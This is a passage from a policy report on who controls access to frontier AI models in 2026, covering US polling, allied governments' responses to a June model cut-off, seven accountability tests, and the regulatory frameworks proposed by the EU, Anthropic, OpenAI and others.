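How long a restriction lasts also depends on whether the people it affects accept the reasons for it. Voters can punish a government, AI workers can refuse to build what their employers want, and allied governments can look for other suppliers. In securitization theory, the audience decides whether an appeal to security succeeds. These three groups want different things.

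### What American voters support

Americans are wary of AI in general. In an AP-NORC poll, 64% said it is developing too fast (Bull, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Eight in ten want the government to prioritise keeping it under human control (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). But CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that people want to slow AI development, not stop it.

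Most Americans would also let the government block a dangerous model. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* reports that 80% of 1,690 adults supported this on 18 and 19 June 2026, while the government's directive was keeping Fable 5 offline. ARI's *National Tracking Poll #2605066* (2026), a May survey of 750 Republican voters for an advocacy group, reports that 81% would let the government delay a release if national security experts found a serious cyber or biological threat.

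Both questions assume the danger is already established. Verasight asked about a system "found to pose a risk", but Anthropic and the government disagreed in June about whether there was such a risk. So these results don't show that people supported the June shutdown.

The AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) reports a more detailed poll of 1,007 likely voters, conducted on 10 and 11 June. Respondents preferred required government review to voluntary review by 65% to 22%, and government-led safety standards to company-led ones by 62% to 24%. The first result conflicts with Executive Order 14409, which made review voluntary, and the second with companies' practice of judging their own models.

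The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) compares eight questions from this poll and finds that support for oversight ranges from 59% to 78%. Republicans supported measures with a security purpose, such as export controls, more than Democrats did (72% to 61%). The questions described different policies rather than one policy with different reasons, so framing is only one possible explanation for the gap. Support also varied with the alternative offered, and backing for a ban on local data centres fell from 57% to 38% when the other option included safety rules. Support for restricted release might fall similarly if a poll offered wide release with strong filters as the alternative.

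Voters are less sure who should hold the power. In Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 66% wanted more regulation, but they most trusted independent experts outside government and industry to do it. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* reports that by February Democrats doubted the government's ability to regulate AI more than Republicans did, presumably largely because of who was president.

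*Trump and AI*, a September poll of 1,007 likely voters, found that 19% approved of President Trump's AI policy, 52% disapproved and 29% were unsure. Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026) quotes a Reuters/Ipsos finding that most voters thought the administration and Congress were taking the risks too lightly, so excessive caution is probably not the main complaint.

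A poll on 25 February, the day after Hegseth's ultimatum, asked about the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. 47% of respondents called penalising the company government overreach, while 29% called it a national security necessity. These figures come from a Chinese document-sharing site's repost of *大多数美国人认为应该允许科技公司设定人工智能限制*, a report by the think tank ITIF. If the repost is accurate, more people sided with the company than against it on the clearest test so far of the security justification.

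### Who should operate the strongest models

In the poll that comes closest to addressing exclusive control, RAND asked 2,000 US adults in March and April 2025 whom they would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable AI (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026, *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*). The most common single answer was "none of the above". Sargent and colleagues treat this as having no opinion, though it could equally mean distrust of everyone on the list. Of those who chose an arrangement, more than half wanted a multinational or public-private partnership. Private firms and the US government got moderate support.

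People's concerns correlated with their choices. On a ten-point scale, each extra point of concern about Chinese dominance was associated with about 14% higher odds of choosing the US government over "none of the above". Each extra point on the importance of monitoring AI was associated with 23% higher odds of choosing a multinational partnership and 9% lower odds of choosing private firms. These are only correlations, but they are unfavourable to developers that use safety to justify their control, because concern about safety was associated with less trust in those companies.

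### Beating China

Few Americans think the United States has the AI lead that the competitiveness argument is meant to protect. In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), a June survey of 3,488 adults, 36% thought China was more advanced in AI and 12% thought the United States was. When asked how important it was for their country to lead, 43% said extremely or very important, with Republicans (54%) more likely to say so than Democrats (34%).

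RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports that 72% of Americans consider US leadership in AI important, but it counts everyone who rated its importance at 6 or more out of 10. Pew's figure would be 77% if it included people who answered "somewhat". Most Americans would like the US to lead in AI, and a large minority care a great deal about it.

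The public mostly accepts competitiveness as a reason to deny technology to rivals, but not as a reason to relax safety rules for American companies. Swartz reports in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* that a majority of 2,702 registered voters in April preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead. Gallup found that 80% of adults would keep rules on safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% preferred speed. In an AI Policy Institute poll, 71% of respondents put keeping powerful AI from America's enemies, and keeping a strategic advantage, ahead of giving developers freedom to innovate.

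Support for working with other countries is also limited. Fox News found in May that 51% of voters favored coordinating with other countries and 49% favored acting independently. Axios' *Americans want AI guardrails but resist key trade-offs, survey finds* (2026) reports that support for international cooperation fell from 47% to 34% if cooperation meant ceding US control.

Wide access does not have strong support either. Fathom's *AI Governance* found that only 36% of respondents thought it very important for the government to build public AI infrastructure, and 40% said the same of cheaper AI for schools and nonprofits.

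### Experiments on the justifications

None of the available experiments directly tests exclusive access. To do that, researchers would describe one restriction, such as giving a model only to approved companies, and randomly vary the reason given for it.

The largest related experiment, reported in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026), surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025. Respondents chose between pairs of imaginary regulatory proposals whose features varied at random, so their choices showed the effect of each feature. They chose proposals that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than ones that put innovation first. Their preferences for government over private regulation, and for international over national rules, were only about a quarter as strong. Americans had no clear preference between national and international rules,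 and Chinese respondents preferred national ones. This suggests that safety is a more persuasive aim than innovation, but the experiment concerned AI in workplaces, policing and war, and did not cover who could use a model.

An older American experiment, described in GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, tested three messages. Some people read that the United States should invest heavily to stay ahead of China, some that an arms race could cause a catastrophic war, and some a similar warning that appealed to the good of all people. Only the second message, which quoted Elon Musk, had much effect, reducing agreement with more investment in military AI by 27%. Three messages and two questions gave six comparisons. If these were independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the usual 5% threshold was about 26%. The result needs repeating, ideally with a speaker whom Americans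 don't already have strong feelings about.

Warning of extinction seems to be a poor way to persuade people. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found existential risk the weakest theme in every demographic group, while jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people. In focus groups for Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026), participants found catastrophic risks plausible once they heard about a real incident, the break-in at Hugging Face. Focus groups can't measure the size of an effect, but the finding makes sense, and it suggests that a company can't easily frighten the public without a concrete example.

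Testing directly whether these justifications raise support would be fairly cheap. Researchers could give three groups a safety, security or competition reason, and a fourth group no reason. They would need about 1,400 people per group, or about 5,500 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in support from 65% to 70%.

### What the July letter endorses

On 28 July, AI workers published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signers included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. They were especially worried about AI systems that design their own successors faster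 than anyone can understand or control.

Signers endorse being able to slow AI development, but signing isn't a call for any company to slow down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many signers, said they "don't want a pause". Signing also doesn't imply support for restricted release, which limits who else may use a company's existing models. Pacing would limit how fast companies build stronger models, including for their own use, so a signer could consistently want slower development and wider access.

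The signers were self-selected and some run the companies, so the number of signatures shows that many insiders are worried, but not what share of the workforce is.

### The split among Trump's technology allies

The June restrictions divided the president's own camp over security and competitiveness. The administration thought national security justified delaying GPT-5.6, while Sacks thought the delay endangered the American lead. Someone can believe the models are dangerous and still oppose the delay on these grounds, if they think falling behind China is worse.

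Many of the investors and executives who spoke to Axios had a narrower complaint. Mark Pincus, who has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, supported clear regulation but said "it's hard to build when there's a moving target". Dan Shipper, who runs the AI subscription service Every, said government involvement was "super important" if officials could balance safety with broad access. Published criteria would address Pincus's objection but not Sacks's. Many of these investors and executives also stood to lose money from delays, which may partly explain why they favored predictable rules.

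### Allied governments after the June cut-off

The June directive showed allied governments that Washington could withdraw an American model within hours. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) point out in *Sovereign by necessity?* that the directive came without published criteria and at first made no exception for allies. Customers usually had no remedy under their contracts. Buying Claude through a large cloud platform didn't help, because the platforms lost the models too. President Macron of France warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight.

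Woodward and Rogoyski think almost no country could respond by building its own frontier AI. The United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used for frontier AI. A cluster of 100,000 advanced chips costs three to five billion dollars. The European Union plans four or five sites of about that size, while SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 already has about 550,000 chips.

More efficient methods give countries with less computing power only limited help. The computing needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, so a country with a tenth of the leaders' computing power could match today's best models in roughly 27 months (8 × log₂ 10), if it learned their methods. By then the leaders would have better models. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate that the cost of the largest training runs has grown 3.5-fold a year since 2020.

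They recommend that countries aim for more modest kinds of control.

| What a country can do itself | Rough cost | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Run open-weight or licensed models on its own computers | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | Another state cutting off access |
| Control its data and audit the systems that use it | Modest, mostly legal work | Foreigners seeing sensitive data |
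| Adapt open-weight models to its languages and needs | Under $10 million per model | Neglect by global suppliers |
| Test models and train people to run them | Tens of millions of dollars a year | Being unable to judge or use AI |

This would keep basic services running and support much routine cyber defence. But attackers might still use better models than the country's defenders have, so access to American models would still matter.

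Europe and Britain are trying to do somewhat more. RUSI reports that the European Commission announced a technological sovereignty package that includes a strategy for open-source AI tools and a proposed law to expand cloud and AI infrastructure. In Britain, a group of companies including BAE Systems and Thales UK said they would design the country's first "fully sovereign frontier AI model". The cut-off strengthened the argument for such projects but probably didn't prompt them, since programmes this large take more than a few weeks to prepare. Diplomacy achieved little. European leaders met Trump and the heads of AI companies at the G7 summit in June but did not discuss the directive.

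### Whether exclusion drives users to Chinese models

There is good evidence that Chinese open-weight models are popular, but little evidence that exclusion made them popular. Alibaba's Qwen is the most downloaded model family on Hugging Face, and Huawei markets DeepSeek's models to customers in Africa and Latin America. In late June Axios reported that use of Chinese open models had surged on OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many companies' models, but it linked the surge to customers' efforts to cut costs.

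RUSI predicts that developing countries will turn to Chinese models if the United States keeps restricting its own. This is plausible, but customers who lost Fable 5 in June could also switch to another American model, such as Claude Opus 4.8. Researchers could test the prediction by comparing American organisations that regained Mythos 5 on 26 June with similar foreign ones that had to wait. If exclusion pushes customers towards Chinese models, the foreign organisations should have adopted them faster, after allowing for price.

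Chinese models are an imperfect alternative for allied governments. Woodward and Rogoyski warn that China could withhold its future models, and that Washington could restrict which Chinese models its allies use. They advise governments to keep copies of weights they have lawfully obtained, along with the computers to run them.

### Acceptance and compliance

Governments that follow American terms don't necessarily find the reasons for them convincing. The United Arab Emirates, which has reportedly invested about $148 billion in AI since early 2024, accepted US export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China to get American chips and a framework for a huge data centre campus. By Beetham's standard, signing such an agreement counts as consent, but that consent means less if the country had no comparable supplier. OpenAI also complied with the government's request in June while publicly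 objecting to the process. Foreign customers who lost access to Fable 5 were given no terms to accept or reject.

People's behavior once they have an alternative is better evidence of acceptance. European governments relied on American GPS for years, but they paid for their own system, Galileo, because the United States, their closest ally, could deny them the signal in a crisis. Europe's AI plans may be a similar hedge, though governments also like to support domestic industry. Whether allied governments keep buying restricted American models once they can run equally good ones themselves will probably show whether they accept the terms or were mostly putting up with them.

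## What would make privileged access accountable

A restriction that protects the public can at first look exactly like one that protects the gatekeeper, because both come with a warning and a list of approved users. They differ in what the gatekeeper will commit to. A gatekeeper that really fears a danger loses little by naming it, setting an end date for the restriction and letting others check, while one that mainly wants to keep out competitors or stay free to act as it likes loses a lot.

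This reasoning gives seven practical tests:

1. The gatekeeper states the threat. It names the ability, the people who might misuse it and the evidence that would show the fear to be mistaken. The words "national security" are not enough.
2. It publishes its criteria for restricting models and for approving users, so that a hospital it turns away can find out what to change.
3. It uses the least restrictive measure that would work. If a filter would stop the attack, there is no need to withhold the whole model.
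4. The restriction ends on a fixed date, or when something happens that outsiders can observe. "When our safeguards are good enough" doesn't count if the company alone decides what is enough.
5. Somebody independent checks the gatekeeper's claims, with enough access to find them false and the freedom to say so publicly.
6. A refused user or developer can appeal to someone other than the original decision-maker, and soon enough to matter. A ruling after six months is useless to a company that wanted a nine-week head start.
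7. Rivals get equal treatment, including when the gatekeeper is one of them. Anthropic limited Fable 5's help with building frontier models but did not limit its own researchers, so it needed a good reason for the difference.

Most of these turn Beetham's questions about rules, reasons and consent into things an outsider can look up. The third comes from constitutional law, where judges often ask whether a government could have achieved its aim with less interference.

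Failing a test doesn't prove bad faith. Officials who have only hours to act can't consult a panel first, so it makes sense to ask more of them as time passes. It's reasonable to expect a stated threat and an end date on the first day, and to expect them to meet the other five tests within a month or so.

### Three arrangements compared

The European Union's AI Act is a useful comparison because it sets out its access powers in published law. Under Article 91, the European Commission can require the developer of a general-purpose model to hand over documentation and other information it needs to check compliance. The request must state its legal basis, its purpose and a deadline. Article 92 lets the Commission's AI Office test the model directly if that information is insufficient, or to investigate a risk serious enough to affect the whole Union. It can ask for access through the developer's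 servers or by other technical means, including source code, and can appoint outside experts to do the testing. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

| Test | Project Glasswing at its launch | Executive Order 14409 | EU AI Act, Articles 91 and 92 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated threat | Mostly: hackers could exploit the model, with test results to support this | Partly: cyber capabilities, in general terms | Yes: each request has to give its purpose |
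| Published criteria | No | No: a classified threshold, and two broad purposes for choosing partners | Yes, though "systemic risk" leaves room for judgement |
| Least restrictive measure | Partly: a filtered public model followed after nine weeks | Mostly: voluntary, with a short government stage | Mostly: information first, then testing, when checking compliance |
| End date | No: Anthropic decided when safeguards were good enough | Partly: 30 days for the government's stage, no limit for the partners' | Partly: a deadline for the developer, but none for the Commission |
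| Independent checking | Partly: the UK's AI Security Institute tested the model, but nobody checked the choice of partners | No | Partly: the Commission may appoint independent experts but doesn't have to |
| Right of appeal | None announced | No: the order creates no enforceable rights | Yes: the EU's courts |
| Equal treatment of rivals | Partly: Google was a partner, but OpenAI was not among those named | Partly: one threshold for all, but only selected companies saw the framework | Mostly: the same duties for every developer offering such models in the EU |

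The EU does best, but these two articles also cover the easiest case, because they let officials inspect a model, which takes nothing away from its users, but not choose who may use it. A separate provision, Article 93, lets the Commission require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. The Commission could enforce these powers only from August 2026, and they largely apply only to models that companies offer in Europe.

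A voluntary scheme like the executive order's doesn't need appeals for developers, because a developer that dislikes it can stay out. Supporters of the order can't use the same argument for a bank that never gets onto the partner list, because the bank didn't choose to be excluded.

A company selling an ordinary product needn't explain whom it sells to. Anthropic's natural defence is that the same applies to it, but this becomes less convincing the more it says that its product affects everybody's security. Choosing partners abroad is harder still, because the company has to decide which governments count as defenders.

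### Repairing the executive order

Under the order, the NSA director both sets the threshold for covered models and decides which models cross it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that nobody outside the agencies could catch a mistake. It proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors. These centres already have technical staff and secure buildings. Their government contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers they would assess. Federal agencies would still make the final decision, as they do when they approve cloud services for government use.

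Under the plan, the National Institute of Standards and Technology would also publish criteria for trusted partners after consulting the NSA and CISA. The criteria would be based on an organisation's function, so a small water company could presumably qualify even without contacts in Washington.

This would be a real improvement, but the research centres would be independent only of the AI companies, not of the Pentagon, which sponsors them and includes the NSA. After the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, a developer might not trust the centres to be neutral. Having the assessors also report to Congress would help.

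The coalition's September letter asks only that the White House publish its framework. According to Stan's summary, the signatories argue that secrecy entrenches the biggest labs while everyone else works without knowing what the framework says. Publishing it wouldn't take away anyone's power to exclude others, but checks such as a right of appeal would mean little if it stayed secret.

### Anthropic's testing regime

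In June, Anthropic (2026) published a legislative framework to accompany Amodei's argument for regulating AI the way governments regulate aircraft. The framework would apply to companies that train models with more than 10²⁵ calculations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A startup that spent $14 million on training would therefore be exempt.

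Each covered developer would test its models for four catastrophic risks and publish the results. It would also engage an outside evaluator, who would see the unredacted risk report and the developer's most capable models. The evaluator would then publish a review, judging among other things whether the developer had redacted too much. A government agency could fine a developer, stop it from deploying more models or, in extreme cases, make it restrict a model already in use.

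Anthropic suggests several ways to restrain the agency. It might have to sue instead of acting on its own authority. It might be allowed to act only on listed grounds, such as a missing evaluation or an evaluator's finding of significant catastrophic risk. It would have to treat equally capable models alike, and developers could challenge its decisions in fast-track court proceedings. In an emergency it could act provisionally, but the measure would lapse unless a court upheld it. With those safeguards, the government could not have shut down Fable 5 just by sending a letter with no details.

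The framework is weaker on privileged access. A developer would have to publish a system card when it released a model for general access, but not when it gave the model only to selected partners. The six-monthly risk reports would cover such a model, but possibly long after the partners had started using it. Partners would have to keep the model secure, but none of the developer's obligations concern how it chooses partners.

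In October, Politico obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. Labs could pay their own evaluators, as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. Anthropic said the bill represented its June framework, but that framework called for evaluators to be financially independent of any one developer and didn't require the risk to be imminent.

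The word "imminent" matters a great deal, because a model that could help someone build a biological weapon might not pose an imminent risk until somebody was trying to build one. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) calls the draft much weaker than a rival bill by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, and argues that the draft might even make a dangerous model legally harder to stop than it is today. That seems right, given how quickly the government stopped two models in June under existing law. But the same high bar would protect companies from arbitrary orders, and no wording can make it easy to block dangerous models and hard to block safe ones when officials can't yet tell them apart. Better testing would do more for both aims than changing the number of deaths in the draft's threshold.

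Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that the company promised changes.

In his November essay, Amodei returned to risk assessments and outside testing and added three principles. The first is embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access like an employee's. They could see models that the company never releases. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had begun working with some voluntarily, and that September's White House accord recommended similar steps. The company can end the arrangement as long as it is voluntary.

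The other two principles are limits on self-improvement and on the overall pace of development. A developer might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, and the government could block risky training. This would give the state a new power to keep a model from everyone by stopping its training. These ideas have some chance because, as Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, Democrats will take control of both houses of Congress in January, though the White House may resist.

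### OpenAI's framework

OpenAI's federal framework, also from June, would leave the final decision on release with the developer. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) examines each of its provisions. Once the Center for AI Standards and Innovation had enough staff, it would have to evaluate the most capable models before public release. It could recommend changes but not block a release. The developer would publish the findings and its response, and would remain liable for severe harm. If the centre missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

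Khan points out that the requirement would therefore be weakest when the centre was busiest. As a hypothetical example, suppose five developers each release eight covered models a year, and one team needs six weeks to evaluate a model. Each team can evaluate about 8.7 models a year, so the centre needs five teams for all 40. With four teams, about five models a year would be released without evaluation, and more if several companies released models in the same month. Khan suggests a time-limited extension when the centre misses a deadline, which would keep pressure on officials without making release automatic.

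The framework's one power to exclude would bar federal agencies from using frontier models that had not gone through a recognised evaluation. Khan thinks this would be easy to enforce, since the government controls its own purchases, but warns that it could amount to telling agencies to buy from a few established companies.

### Certification at home and abroad

Altman has also proposed a US-led international forum, which Axios describes as an equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). It would certify countries, companies and safety standards. A country that didn't comply could lose access to frontier models and markets.

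Such a forum could spread safety standards faster than a treaty that offers members nothing in return, but it would make privileged access a tool of foreign policy. It could also repeat the unequal treatment in the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, which requires most members to accept IAEA inspections but leaves them voluntary for the five nuclear powers it recognises. An AI forum would pass the test of equal treatment only if it could refuse to certify an American company. Its leverage would also shrink as open-weight models improved.

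In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposes that the government authorise several private bodies to certify developers, so that there is no single gatekeeper. Developers could choose among these bodies or sell their models without certification, but only certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of those models. Certification would apply to whole companies and their practices, so it would also cover models that only a company's own staff use.

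Developers could pick the most lenient certifier. Ball's proposal includes safeguards against this. Anthropic worries about "evaluator shopping" under its own plan, and suggests that agencies rate evaluators and, in high-stakes cases, assign the best ones at random.

| Proposal | Who could exclude | What would restrain them |
|---|---|---|
| Federation of American Scientists | The security agencies, as now | Outside assessors and published partner criteria |
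| Coalition letter | The same agencies and companies as now | Public scrutiny |
| Anthropic's June framework | A government agency | Listed grounds for action, equal treatment and courts |
| Amodei's November outline | The government, over training as well as release | Whatever limits Congress writes into the law |
| OpenAI's framework | The developer, and federal agencies as buyers | Disclosure and liability |
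| Altman's forum | The United States and other members | Disagreement among members, and rival suppliers |
| Ball | Competing private certifiers | Government oversight, and developers' freedom to stay out |

### Giving more people the strongest models

All of these proposals leave somebody in charge of the strongest models. Under other measures, the people who are supposed to check that person would get their own models.

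Legislatures, courts and public auditors are the natural candidates to check claims about frontier models. In June, Anthropic and the government disagreed about whether other models could find the same flaws as Fable 5. If a judge's own experts had had access to the models, they could have settled much of the disagreement within days by testing them. With the same access, Congress's auditors could check an agency's claim that a model was too dangerous to release.

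Amodei proposed a related right for the public. Anyone facing regulatory or legal action by the government would get access to AI at least as capable as any the government may use in that action. This would stop a tax office from overwhelming a small business with better AI, but it wouldn't help someone whom a company had refused access.

If a court uses a model on the developer's servers, the developer could cut off the court's access or perhaps see what the court asks. If the court keeps its own copy of the weights, it is more independent, but spies have one more place to steal them from. A reasonable compromise would be for a few public bodies to share a well-guarded facility that neither the developers nor the president's staff run.

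Having more people check for abuse also helps only if they don't all rely on the same evidence. If three auditors work independently and each has a 40% chance of noticing an abuse, the chance that at least one notices is about 78% (1 − 0.6³). If all three read the same company report, that chance stays close to 40%. Similarly, having several companies with top models adds little accountability if one official approves all their partners.

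The philosopher Nick Bostrom would spread ownership instead of access. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), he imagines one or more companies developing AGI under government rules, with shares that anyone in the world can buy. Foreigners would share in the profits and have some influence, which might make them less afraid of an American lead. The plan's main attraction is that companies and stock markets already exist, whereas an international AI project would have to start from nothing.

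Anthropic's stock market debut in November was a step in this direction, but open ownership would spread the wealth from AI better than it would spread control. Someone who invests $1,000 in a company worth $1 trillion owns a billionth of it. Shareholders don't get to use unreleased models or learn who does, and most of the world's people have no money to invest.

### Secrecy, delay and rules written by the leaders

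Publishing a threshold could show attackers which models are worth stealing and help developers score just below it. But attackers can already compare models on public tests such as ExploitBench. Officials could also publish the abilities they test for and the names of the people who decide, while keeping the test questions and exact scores secret.

Officials could even prove that they hadn't moved a secret threshold. They would write the threshold and a long random number in a document, run the document through a hash function, which turns any file into a short fingerprint, and publish the fingerprint. Nobody can work out the document from the fingerprint, but once officials released the document, anyone could check that it matched. A good time to release it would be when open-weight models had passed the threshold and attackers could learn nothing useful from the document.

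Outside review takes time, and a few weeks can matter when a lead lasts only months. The Federation of American Scientists replies that the delay is manageable because its research centres already have contracts, staff and secure facilities. They could also carry out the review during the government's existing 30 days rather than after them. In a real emergency the review could come afterwards, as in Anthropic's framework.

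The hardest problem is that leading companies know the most about the technology and will therefore help to write the rules. Under OpenAI's framework, the government's centre would work with developers, using data they supplied, to develop its measures of self-improving AI. Khan argues that this matters more than the wording of the law, because whoever defines the measure decides what counts as dangerous. Khan would accept the companies' expertise but have the public body publish its methods, get independent validation and keep the final say. Changes to binding rules should go through public consultation. Khan also notes that with only about five frontier developers, the government could do the assessments itself without building a private industry of assessors.

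Publicity helps too. Critics could read Anthropic's draft bill only because somebody leaked it. They found its weak points within days of reading it, and the company agreed to revise it.

Secrecy is a weak justification for failing most of the seven tests. An end date, a right of appeal, equal treatment and criteria for choosing partners reveal nothing about how an attack works. The June directive could have included an expiry date and the name of an official to appeal to without helping hackers. Independent checkers with security clearance can read secret evidence, and American judges already examine classified evidence in private in some cases. Only the stated threat, the threshold for models and the reasons a milder measure would fail may need partial secrecy, and even then the gatekeeper can describe the kind of danger without revealing the technique.
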